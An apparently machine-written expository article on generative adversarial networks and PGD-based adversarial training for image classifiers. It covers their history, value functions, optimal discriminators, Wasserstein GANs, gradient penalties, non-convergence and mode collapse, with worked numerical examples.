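# Adversarial training that generates progressively harder examples: generative adversarial networks and projected gradient descent

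## Two training loops that make their own hard examples

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and adversarial training both train a machine-learning model against an opponent that keeps producing new examples to exploit the model's current weaknesses. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, turns random noise into synthetic examples such as images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether an example is real or generated. In adversarial training, an algorithm makes small changes to real inputs so that a classifier gets them wrong, and the classifier then trains on the altered inputs. This algorithm is often projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an input in several small steps. Researchers use GANs mainly to produce realistic data, and adversarial training to make classifiers harder to mislead.

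### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. The discriminator in a GAN is also a classifier, with two classes, real and generated. Both are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets a network's weights. The network processes examples that come with correct answers, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong each of its answers is. The training program then uses calculus to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers then measure accuracy on test data not used in training, because a network can fit its training data closely and still fail to generalise,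 that is, to do well on new data.

With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, which shows how to change the image so that the network does worse on it. PGD uses this gradient to change the image directly. A GAN passes it further back, from the pixels of a fake image to the weights of the generator that made it.

Much of the early work on both methods used two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include aeroplanes, frogs and ships. MNIST is much easier, and a method that works on it may not work on CIFAR-10.

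### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to people, but a network labels only one of them correctly. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated norm (a rule for the size of a change). Under the maximum norm, a common choice, epsilon limits how much any single pixel's value may change.

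Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named the effect in image-recognition networks. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and found one for every sample they tried. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. So the size of the change matters much less than its direction.

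In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple reason why small changes to an image can fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by epsilon, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total shifts by epsilon × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves only by epsilon. Random noise mostly cancels out because it pushes the total up about as often as down. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they used this idea to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in the direction that raises the loss.

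### Early history

Planning for the worst case is older than neural networks. In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose maximum risk (its highest expected loss) is smallest, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) recast the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nature picks the true distribution of the data, and the experimenter picks a decision rule without knowing that distribution. Wald admitted that Nature hardly wants to maximise the experimenter's risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if it did.

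Ian Goodfellow co-authored the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. The next year, *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. FGSM followed that December.

Three years later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the robustness work into Wald's form and credited him. They split the task into an inner maximisation, which searches for the permitted change to the input that most raises the loss, and an outer minimisation, which updates the weights to lower the loss on that changed input. The opponent is no longer hypothetical, because a program, PGD, carries out the search.

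### Why a fixed set of hard examples runs out

A simpler approach is to collect difficult examples once and train on those. Computer-vision researchers had long done something similar by randomly stretching or shifting their training images, and by hard-negative mining, which picks out the training examples a model gets wrong and trains on them again. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that the random deformations come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has learned. Mining does respond to the model, but it can only select from existing images.

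They instead kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it with new ones. A small network trained this way on MNIST had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This modest gain was on ordinary test images, and it appeared only when they also perturbed the signals between the network's layers.

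Goodfellow and colleagues ran a more informative comparison using FGSM. An ordinarily trained MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. When they recomputed the examples throughout training to match the network's current weights, the error fell to 17.9%. Control networks trained on random noise within the same per-pixel limit still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, so training on undirected noise gave almost no protection. The control does not show how much of the improvement came from aiming the changes at the network's errors and how much came from updating them during training. Separating the two would require another control trained on adversarial examples that were computed once and then kept fixed.

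The case against a fixed opponent is better worked out for generative models, because an older method, noise-contrastive estimation, had one. It fits a model of the data by training it to tell real samples from samples of a noise distribution that the user picks in advance. Goodfellow and colleagues write in the GAN paper that learning in this method "slows dramatically" once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. By then the model can easily reject the noise without learning the data in finer detail.

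In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for about the simplest possible case. The data and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, with centres a distance *R* apart. A model that starts out equal to the noise has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The lowest possible loss is of the order of exp(−*R*²/8), which for *R* = 10 is a few millionths. The loss is almost perfectly flat around the correct answer, and the number of steps ordinary gradient descent needs grows exponentially with *R*.

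One remedy is to update the noise as the model learns. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, considered the extreme version, in which a copy of the model becomes the new noise after every learning step. The expected gradient is then half that of maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

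Liu and colleagues also showed that rescaling every gradient to the same length overcomes the flatness in the bell-curve example without changing the noise, so an adaptive opponent is not the only remedy. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) cites experiments in which GAN-style updates to the noise sped up learning, but finds that the statistically best noise differs from the data, so the best opponent is not always a perfect imitator. These results support the narrower claim that a model learns little from an opponent that has become too easy, and that updating the opponent is one good way to prevent this.

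### Three meanings of "harder"

Writers on both methods speak of examples that become harder, and they can mean any of three things.

In one sense, an example is harder if it has a **higher loss on the current model**. Both methods make examples harder in this sense within a single round. PGD raises the classifier's loss from step to step, and a generator update changes the fakes so that the current discriminator is more likely to classify them as real. But the loss need not rise over the whole of training. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on their adversarial training examples fall steadily, because the classifier was learning to handle them. In the self-copying scheme that Goodfellow analysed, the value of the game stays at −2 log 2 at every step, however much the model improves.

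An example's loss also depends on the network being tested. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the original network misclassified only 40.9% of the FGSM examples made against their adversarially trained network, less than half the rate for examples made against the original. The later examples, fitted to the newer network, were easier for the old one.

In robustness training, harder examples come from a stronger attack, which gets closer to the highest loss attainable within a fixed limit on the change. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each colour value to move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and trained with seven PGD steps. The trained classifier got 50.0% of test images right against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. The network and the limit were the same in both tests; only the search had improved. In the basic method the number of steps stays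 constant during training, although some later methods raise it on a schedule.

A search on the current weights can also be too weak to find a damaging change that exists. In the FGSM experiments on MNIST, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples computed on the original network's weights, compared with 17.9% on examples computed on its own. So for at least some images, the single step on its own weights missed a damaging change.

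For GANs, a harder example is a fake that is closer to real data. A generator's first output looks like static. If training goes well, its output comes to share the statistics of the real images, until even a very good discriminator could only guess. How close a fake is to the data does not depend on which discriminator judges it, so a generator can improve while the discriminator's loss stays level. PGD has no counterpart to this, because its examples start as real images and move away from them, up to the limit of the perturbation budget.

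### How the two loops differ

The GAN loop alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. The program feeds random noise to the generator to produce a batch of fakes, then updates the discriminator on those fakes and a batch of real examples. It then generates new fakes from fresh noise, runs them through the discriminator, and adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator is more likely to classify similar fakes as real. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator update per generator update in their experiments because that required the least computation. The generator never receives the real examples and learns about them only through the discriminator's gradients.

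Mądry and colleagues' method of robustness training trains only one network, the classifier. For each labelled image, the program picks a random starting point within the perturbation budget and takes PGD steps while the classifier's weights stay fixed. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, using the original label. Each time the same image is used again, the search starts from a new random point.

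A generator's weights retain what it has learned about making fakes, while PGD usually keeps nothing from earlier searches. PGD's examples differ from one pass to the next mainly because the classifier has changed and, to a lesser extent, because the starting point has. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes variants that begin the search from the change computed for the previous batch, or for the same image on the previous pass through the data.

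Because of this difference in memory, a generator can lag behind its discriminator or get too far ahead of it, and much of the difficulty of GANs comes from keeping the two balanced. PGD does not have this problem because each search uses the current classifier. But the searches add computation, since a seven-step attack needs seven gradient calculations for every batch before the weight update can begin.

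The two loops also differ in which network people keep after training. In the usual formulation of each, it is the one that minimises the objective against its opponent's best reply. For a GAN this is the generator, which goes on to produce images while the discriminator typically goes unused. In robustness training it is the classifier, and the adversarial examples have no further use after the weight update. However, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that features from the discriminator could improve classifiers when labelled data are scarce.

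## How a generator learns to make fakes that are harder to detect

A generator never receives real images, so the quality of its fakes depends on what the discriminator measures and how that measurement changes the generator's weights. The 2014 GAN paper expresses both in a single formula. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to prove that idealised training ends with fakes that have exactly the same distribution as the real data.

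### The algorithm and its value function

Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example x is real, and G(z) for the example that the generator makes from random noise z. Each round of the algorithm has two stages:

1. The program updates the discriminator's weights to raise the average of log D(x) over a batch of real examples plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over an equal number of fakes. It repeats this stage k times, with new batches each time.
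2. The program draws new noise and updates the generator's weights once, to lower the average of log(1 − D(G(z))). The discriminator's weights stay fixed.

The second stage changes the generator's weights rather than a single image, so it also changes the fakes the generator will make from other noise inputs.

Training the discriminator to completion before every generator update would be too slow, and the discriminator would overfit a finite training set. A few steps per update keep it close to its best as long as the generator changes slowly. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step (k = 1). In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) still recommended one step for each network and noted that extra discriminator steps usually brought no clear improvement.

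Both stages act on the same quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over the real data in the first term and over the noise in the second. Neither term can exceed zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The first term is zero if the discriminator gives every real example a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as D(x) approaches 0 on real examples. The second term is zero if the discriminator gives every fake a probability of 0, and it falls as the discriminator gives fakes higher probabilities. A higher V means better detection. A discriminator that assigns 1/2 to every example has a V of 2 log(1/2) = −log 4, or about −1.386.

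The discriminator's updates raise V, and the generator's updates lower it. Only the second term contains G, so the generator can lower V only by making fakes with a higher D. For the discriminator, maximising V is the same as minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-class classifier.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the real data, and p_g(x) its probability in the generator's output. V is then a sum, over every possible x, of

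p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

If the discriminator can be any function at all, its value at one x places no limit on its value at another, so each of these expressions can have its own maximum. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero and solving gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This is a maximum because the second derivative is always negative. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) proves that no other discriminator reaches the same value if the generator gives every possible x some probability.

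If real and fake examples arrive equally often, D*(x) is the true probability that x is real. An image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output gets 0.75. The formula also implies that D*/(1 − D*) equals p_data/p_g. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates how far the generator under-produces or over-produces each kind of image, even though nobody can calculate either probability directly. Goodfellow regards estimating this ratio as the main difference between GANs and other deep generative models. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) uses the formula as the starting point for a way to train other kinds of image generator.

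### What the generator minimises

Putting D* back into the value function gives C(G), the value that a generator obtains against the best possible discriminator:

C(G) = E_data[log(p_data / (p_data + p_g))] + E_fakes[log(p_g / (p_data + p_g))]

To simplify this, let m be the equal mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Both denominators equal 2m, so each logarithm contributes −log 2, and together they contribute −log 4. What remains is a pair of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over examples drawn from p. It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Half the sum of the pair is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

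JS(p_data, p_g) = ½ KL(p_data ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_g ‖ m)

The result is

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JS(p_data, p_g).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and log 2 (Chen, 2026, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*). C(G) therefore ranges from −1.386 to 0. It is 0 when the fakes never overlap with the data, and it reaches its minimum only when p_g equals p_data, in which case D* is 1/2 everywhere.

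### A two-outcome example

Suppose half the real data are copies of image A and half are copies of image B, so p_data is (0.5, 0.5). The table shows a generator that starts by producing A nine times out of ten and gradually moves toward producing both equally often.

| Generator's output (A, B) | D*(A) | D*(B) | Best detection accuracy | C(G) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.357 | 0.833 | 70% | −1.183 | 0.102 |
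| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.455 | 0.556 | 55% | −1.376 | 0.005 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | −1.386 | 0 |

At the start, the discriminator's best rule is to call every A fake and every B real. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, this rule correctly classifies half of the real images and 90% of the fakes, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Each fake A is identical to a real A, so the discriminator succeeds only because the generator makes A too often. A GAN's loss can therefore penalise a lack of variety as well as unrealistic images.

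The discriminator's output also determines which changes lower the generator's loss. A fake A contributes log(1 − 0.357) = −0.442 to that loss, and a fake B contributes log(1 − 0.833) = −1.792, so the generator lowers its loss by making fewer As and more Bs.

If the discriminator never changed, though, the generator would minimize its loss by making only Bs. A newly trained discriminator could then detect the fakes with 75% accuracy, which is worse for the generator than where it started. The generator therefore has to change in small steps, with discriminator updates in between. Goodfellow compares this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, except that here the reward changes as the discriminator learns. The generator also receives the reward's gradient, which shows how to increase the reward.

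The best possible accuracy, shown in the table, is 1/2 plus half the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions (0.4, then 0.1, then 0). Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, built a GAN whose ideal generator minimises this distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The output of the best discriminator for that objective can jump between 0 and 1, which can give the generator badly behaved gradients, so they limited how quickly the discriminator's output may change from one image to the next.

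The Jensen–Shannon divergence also shrinks faster than the discriminator's advantage over guessing. Between the first two rows, the advantage falls by a factor of four, from 20 percentage points to 5, while the divergence falls by a factor of about 20. Near the end of training, a visible mismatch may therefore change the value of the game very little.

### Why the original loss gives a weak signal early on

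Early in training, the fakes look nothing like the data, and the discriminator soon assigns them a probability D of being real that is close to 0. The discriminator computes D by applying the logistic function to a score, and the slope of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), with respect to that score is −D. The loss is therefore almost flat for these fakes. A fake with D = 0.01 has a weight of only 0.01 in the generator's update, so the worst fakes, which most need to change, affect the update least.

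Goodfellow and colleagues left the discriminator's loss unchanged but trained the generator to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. Its slope with respect to the score is −(1 − D), so the same fake now has a weight of 0.99, 99 times as large as under the original loss. The two losses give equal weights at D = 0.5, while at D = 0.9 the original gives 0.9 and the new one 0.1. The change therefore shifts the greatest weight from fakes that already pass for real to those that the discriminator catches. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the 2014 paper's own implementation used the non-saturating loss, which became the standard choice.

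In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) measured how serious the problem was. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. As the discriminator improved, the gradient of the original loss shrank by a factor of up to 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator updates. The Jensen–Shannon result requires the best possible discriminator, but that discriminator gives the generator the weakest signal. The gradients of the non-saturating loss instead grew as the discriminator improved, but they also became noisier, and updates based on them made the images worse.

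### The non-saturating loss has a different target

The 2014 paper states that the non-saturating loss leads to the same end point as the original loss. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that this holds only if the generator can match the data exactly, as it can in the two-image example. Otherwise the two losses have different targets. Against the best discriminator, the non-saturating loss minimises a multiple of KL(m ‖ p_data), where m is again the equal mixture of data and fakes.

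Shannon and colleagues tested this on data drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, with a generator that could produce only one. Training with the original loss settled close to the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the non-saturating loss led to a result close to the minimum of the new divergence. The new divergence heavily penalises fakes that fall where real examples are rare, but gives little penalty when the generator fails to cover some of the real data. They suggest this is one reason GANs often produce realistic images with too little variety, a failure related to mode collapse.

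Their result also settles two earlier puzzles. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* describes a GAN with the non-saturating loss that learned a task on which the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient, and took such cases as evidence against viewing GAN training as the minimisation of a divergence. Shannon and colleagues replied that these cases rule out only the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou had written the non-saturating objective as KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JS(p_data, p_g), and suspected a fault because the minus sign seemed to push the two distributions apart. The expression equals 2 KL(m ‖ p_data), which is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so minimising it does not push them apart.

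### What the convergence proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the fakes' distribution converges to that of the data. The proof assumes that:

- both networks have enough capacity to represent whatever functions they need;
- the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update;
- each generator update changes the distribution p_g directly, in a small step that lowers C(G).

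For any fixed discriminator, V depends linearly on p_g because it is an average over the fakes. C(G) is the maximum of all these linear functions, so it is convex, or bowl-shaped. It therefore has no false minima where the generator could get stuck, and small downhill steps lead to the lowest point, where p_g equals p_data.

Real training breaks all of these conditions. A real generator can produce only some distributions, and Biau and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the true distribution of complex data to be among them. One update per round does not bring the discriminator to its optimum. Training also adjusts the networks' weights rather than adjusting probabilities directly. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that V is not convex in the generator's weights or concave (dome-shaped) in the discriminator's, so the usual guarantees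 of convergence do not apply and training can cycle. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their proof does not fully apply to real networks, and relied on the fact that such networks work well in practice.

A further difficulty is that V is an average over the true distribution, but a program has only a sample from it. Biau and colleagues proved a more realistic bound that allows for a limited discriminator and limited data. Suppose the available discriminators can come within ε of the optimal one at every x, and there are n training examples. The trained generator's expected Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at most a constant times (ε² + 1/√n) above the lowest that any available generator could reach.

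They illustrated the bound with 100,000 points from a one-dimensional distribution. As they increased the discriminator from two layers to five, the generator's output moved closer to the true distribution. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a stronger discriminator is harder to optimise and needs more data. The bound also assumes that the optimal discriminator is never close to certain about any example, which is unlikely early in training. It applies to the best solution to the game and doesn't guarantee that alternating updates will find that solution.

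### The first experiments and their scores

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Toronto Face Database. The usual score for a generative model is the likelihood of the test data, but a GAN doesn't calculate how probable an image is. They therefore estimated the likelihood with a Parzen window, which places a small bell curve on each of many generated images and adds the curves together. The more probability this total gives to the test images, the better the score.

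On MNIST, the GAN scored 225, ahead of three earlier models with 214, 138 and 121. On the faces, it scored 2,057 and came second to a model with 2,110, although the margins of error overlapped. For CIFAR-10, the researchers showed only sample images. They warned that the estimate varies a good deal and works poorly for data with many dimensions, but they knew of no better method.

The method is less reliable than that warning suggests. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) applied it to real MNIST training images, which no model should outscore, and got 243. They then grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters and used each cluster's average image as a "generated" sample. This crude model scored 313, even though its true likelihood is zero. Because the method ranks cluster averages above real data, a score of 225 for a GAN and 214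 for another model is not evidence that the GAN is better. Theis and colleagues advised against using the method. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) cites a later finding that another technique, annealed importance sampling, estimates likelihoods about a hundred times more accurately.

The other evidence was the generated images, which Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only were "at least competitive with the better generative models". To show that the generator had not memorised its training data, they printed the most similar training image beside some of the samples. This check is also weak, because a model that merely stored shifted copies of its training images could pass it. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels could change which training image counted as the nearest.

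## Why training a generator against a discriminator stalls, cycles or collapses

GAN training often fails to reach the end point described in the 2014 proof, where the fakes match the data and the discriminator can only guess. The discriminator can become so accurate that its gradients no longer help the generator, or the two networks can circle the end point without settling. Some generators produce only a few kinds of image, and a discriminator with too little data can memorise its training set. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

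### When the discriminator gets too far ahead

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can guide the generator only if the real and generated distributions overlap, and Arjovsky and Bottou showed why they usually don't. A generator typically turns a short list of random numbers into an image with far more pixel values, so its outputs form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, much as a curve drawn on paper covers none of the paper's area. There is strong evidence that real images also lie close to a thin surface. Two such surfaces may cross, but the crossings almost always contain a negligible share of both distributions.

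There is therefore a perfect discriminator, which gives almost every real image a probability of 1 and almost every fake a probability of 0. Its output is constant around both, so a small change to a fake doesn't change its score, and the generator receives a gradient of zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however close the surface containing the fakes is to the one containing the real images.

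Arjovsky and Bottou also proved a bound for discriminators that are only nearly perfect, as real ones are. If a discriminator's output and slope together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than δ, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than Mδ/(1 − δ), where M measures how much the fakes change when the generator's weights change, so the gradient vanishes as δ approaches zero. In their experiment with frozen generators, some of the new discriminators reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates.

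One remedy is to replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. To turn one distribution into the other, probability has to be moved, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance it travels. Suppose every real example is at 0 on a line and every fake is at θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it does not indicate which way to move the fakes. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as the fakes approach the data. *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020) makes the same comparison.

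Nobody can compute the lowest cost directly for distributions of images. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) uses an equivalent formula instead:

W = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_fakes[f(x)],

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A network called the critic takes the place of the discriminator and learns f. It gives each example a score rather than a probability. If the fakes are at θ = 3, the best critic is f(x) = −x, which scores real examples 0 and fakes −3, a gap of 3. Its slope at the fakes is −1 however far away they are, so a better critic no longer means a weaker signal for the generator.

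Without the limit on the slope, the critic could widen the gap forever by scaling up all its scores. *Wasserstein GAN* enforced the limit by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, and updated the critic five times for each generator update. The paper calls clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. The critic learns slowly if the range is too wide, because the weights take a long time to reach its ends, and gradients can vanish in a critic with many layers if the range is too narrow.

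*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. The method, WGAN-GP, picks random points on the straight lines between real and generated examples and adds a multiple of (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)² to the critic's loss at those points. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) notes that this keeps the critic close enough to the slope limit while avoiding the computational problems of clipping.

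### Raising the resolution in stages

High-resolution images make this problem worse because they contain more details that can reveal a fake. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) therefore started with images of 4 × 4 pixels and repeatedly doubled the resolution until they reached 1024 × 1024. At each doubling they added layers to both networks and kept training the older ones. The new layers' influence rose gradually from zero while the discriminator saw 800,000 real images, and training then continued for another 800,000 before the next doubling.

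At low resolution, the networks learn the overall layout of a face or room. The layout is largely right by the time higher resolutions add fine detail, so the generator never has to learn both at once. The difficulty rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well either network is doing.

Karras and colleagues compared otherwise identical WGAN-GP training with and without progressive growing, at 128 × 128 pixels. They measured the Wasserstein distance between small patches of real and generated images at several scales, where lower is better. Progressive growing reduced the average from 9.28 to 4.28 on celebrity faces and from 11.25 to 7.60 on bedrooms. It also saved time because small images take less computation. At full resolution, the progressive version processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours, and they estimated that the ordinary version would have needed about 520 hours.

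### When the two networks circle each other

GAN training may not converge even with better gradients. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) points out that gradient descent is designed to find a low value of one loss, while training a GAN requires finding an equilibrium, where neither network can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights.

A game with two numbers shows the difference. Let V = ab, where one player changes *a* to lower V and the other changes *b* to raise it. The only equilibrium is *a* = *b* = 0. The gradient of V is *b* with respect to *a*, and *a* with respect to *b*. If both players take steps of 0.1 at the same time, then

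a_new = a − 0.1b and b_new = b + 0.1a.

Squaring both and adding them gives 1.01(a² + b²), because the cross terms cancel. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at every step, and by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. The pair spirals outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. With steps of size *h* the factor is √(1 + h²), so the spiral widens more slowly with smaller steps, but it always widens. If the players take turns instead, the pair follows a closed loop and gets no closer to equilibrium.

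Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in about the simplest possible GAN. Every real example is at 0. The generator has a single weight, θ, and always outputs θ, while the discriminator has a single weight, ψ, and gives *x* the score ψ*x*. Near the equilibrium, the value function behaves like V = ab/2. While the fake is on one side of 0, the discriminator's slope keeps changing in the direction that pushes the fake toward 0. The slope is steepest when the fake reaches 0, so the next update carries the fake past it. The slope then has to reverse, and the process repeats on the other side.

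This example depends on the data lying on a thin surface, here a single point. Earlier researchers had proved that GAN training converges near the equilibrium when both distributions are spread through the whole space, but image distributions probably aren't. Wasserstein GANs also fail to converge in the one-weight example when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update, whether they use weight clipping or WGAN-GP. WGAN-GP pushes the critic's slope towards 1 even when the fakes are exactly right, which drives them away again. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that WGAN-GP had nonetheless worked well in practice, and left the reason to future research.

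Their remedy is a zero-centred gradient penalty, which pushes the discriminator's slope toward 0 instead of 1. It has two versions:

- R₁ = (γ/2) E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²], which applies to real examples;
- R₂ = (γ/2) E_fakes[‖∇D(x)‖²], which applies to generated ones.

Here D(x) is the discriminator's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the game V = ab, *b* corresponds to the discriminator's slope, so its update becomes b_new = b + 0.1(a − γb). The extra term acts like friction. With γ = 1, a pair that starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 is less than 1% of its original distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps. With γ = 2, the pair approaches the equilibrium without circling it.

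Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty also makes full-sized GANs converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium, the steps are small and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. On two-dimensional data, the penalties did only slightly better than no penalty or WGAN-GP. The difference was much clearer on images. Without a penalty, generators trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and on 1024-pixel faces soon produced little variety, while training with R₁ remained stable.

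*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) explains more generally why penalties help. It studies games in which each player's weights pass through nonlinear functions before entering a simpler game. If the simpler game is strictly curved for at least one player, training with very small steps typically converges. Otherwise, as with V = ab, training can circle forever. Adding a small penalty supplies the missing curvature but slightly shifts the equilibrium. R₁ causes no shift when the generator can match the data, because the discriminator's slope at the equilibrium is already zero.

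Circling may not be the only reason that training diverges. Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, point out that the usual algorithm only approximates the downhill path of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It implicitly fits each fake to its own target by minimising the squared error between them, although only the two sets as a whole need to match. Huang and Zhang argue that this stricter fitting can by itself make a GAN diverge, and suggest measuring the similarity between the sets instead.

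### Mode collapse

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could cause "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different noise inputs into the same output. Researchers now call this mode collapse because the generator fails to cover some of the modes, or clusters, of the data.

*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) generalizes the earlier two-image example by proving that the best generator against any fixed, continuous discriminator makes only images with the highest possible score, which may mean a single image. Barnett reproduces an experiment by Luke Metz and colleagues in which the data formed several separate clusters. The generator covered one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject its current output,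 so mode collapse can be a form of cycling.

A discriminator that scores images one at a time can detect repetition only indirectly, by learning that a certain kind of image is usually fake. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* introduced minibatch discrimination, which also gives the discriminator learned statistics about the whole batch. Karras and colleagues simplified this to a single number. They calculate how much each of the discriminator's internal features varies across the batch and supply the average as an extra input to a late layer. This number is lower for a batch of fakes that are too alike than for a batch of real images. On the celebrity faces, the simpler method reduced the patch distance from 8.07 to 7.04, while minibatch discrimination raised it to 9.84.

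The benefit was smaller in a direct count of modes. Stacked MNIST combines three handwritten digits in each image, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. With the extra number, a small progressively grown GAN produced 881 of these combinations, up from 857.

### Missing variety that the discriminator cannot detect

Even a generator that does well against every available discriminator may lack variety. Arora and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, traced this to the discriminator's limited size. They found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance measured on training samples isn't guaranteed to be close to its value for the full distributions. For example, a finite sample from a continuous distribution has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of log 2 from that distribution.

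They therefore defined the neural net distance, which is the largest gap between real and fake examples that any discriminator of a given design can find. This distance does generalise from samples, because a network with a limited number of weights can compute only a limited range of functions. In a large enough random sample of real images, every such network has nearly the same average output as over the full distribution. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

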